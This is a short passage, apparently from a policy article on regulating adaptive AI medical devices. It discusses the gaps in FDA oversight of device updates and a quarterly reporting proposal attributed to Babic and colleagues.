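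The United States has since adopted the protocols, while the EU's AI Act contains the principle but does not yet apply it to medical devices. The regulator's role in monitoring is less complete. FDA can require a maker to report a device that does not work as planned, but under its guidance it otherwise asks for a summary of past changes only when the maker files a new submission. If the maker never needs to file one, FDA may not see how the updates performed. The quarterly reports that Babic and colleagues propose would give the agency some of that information while the version was still in use.
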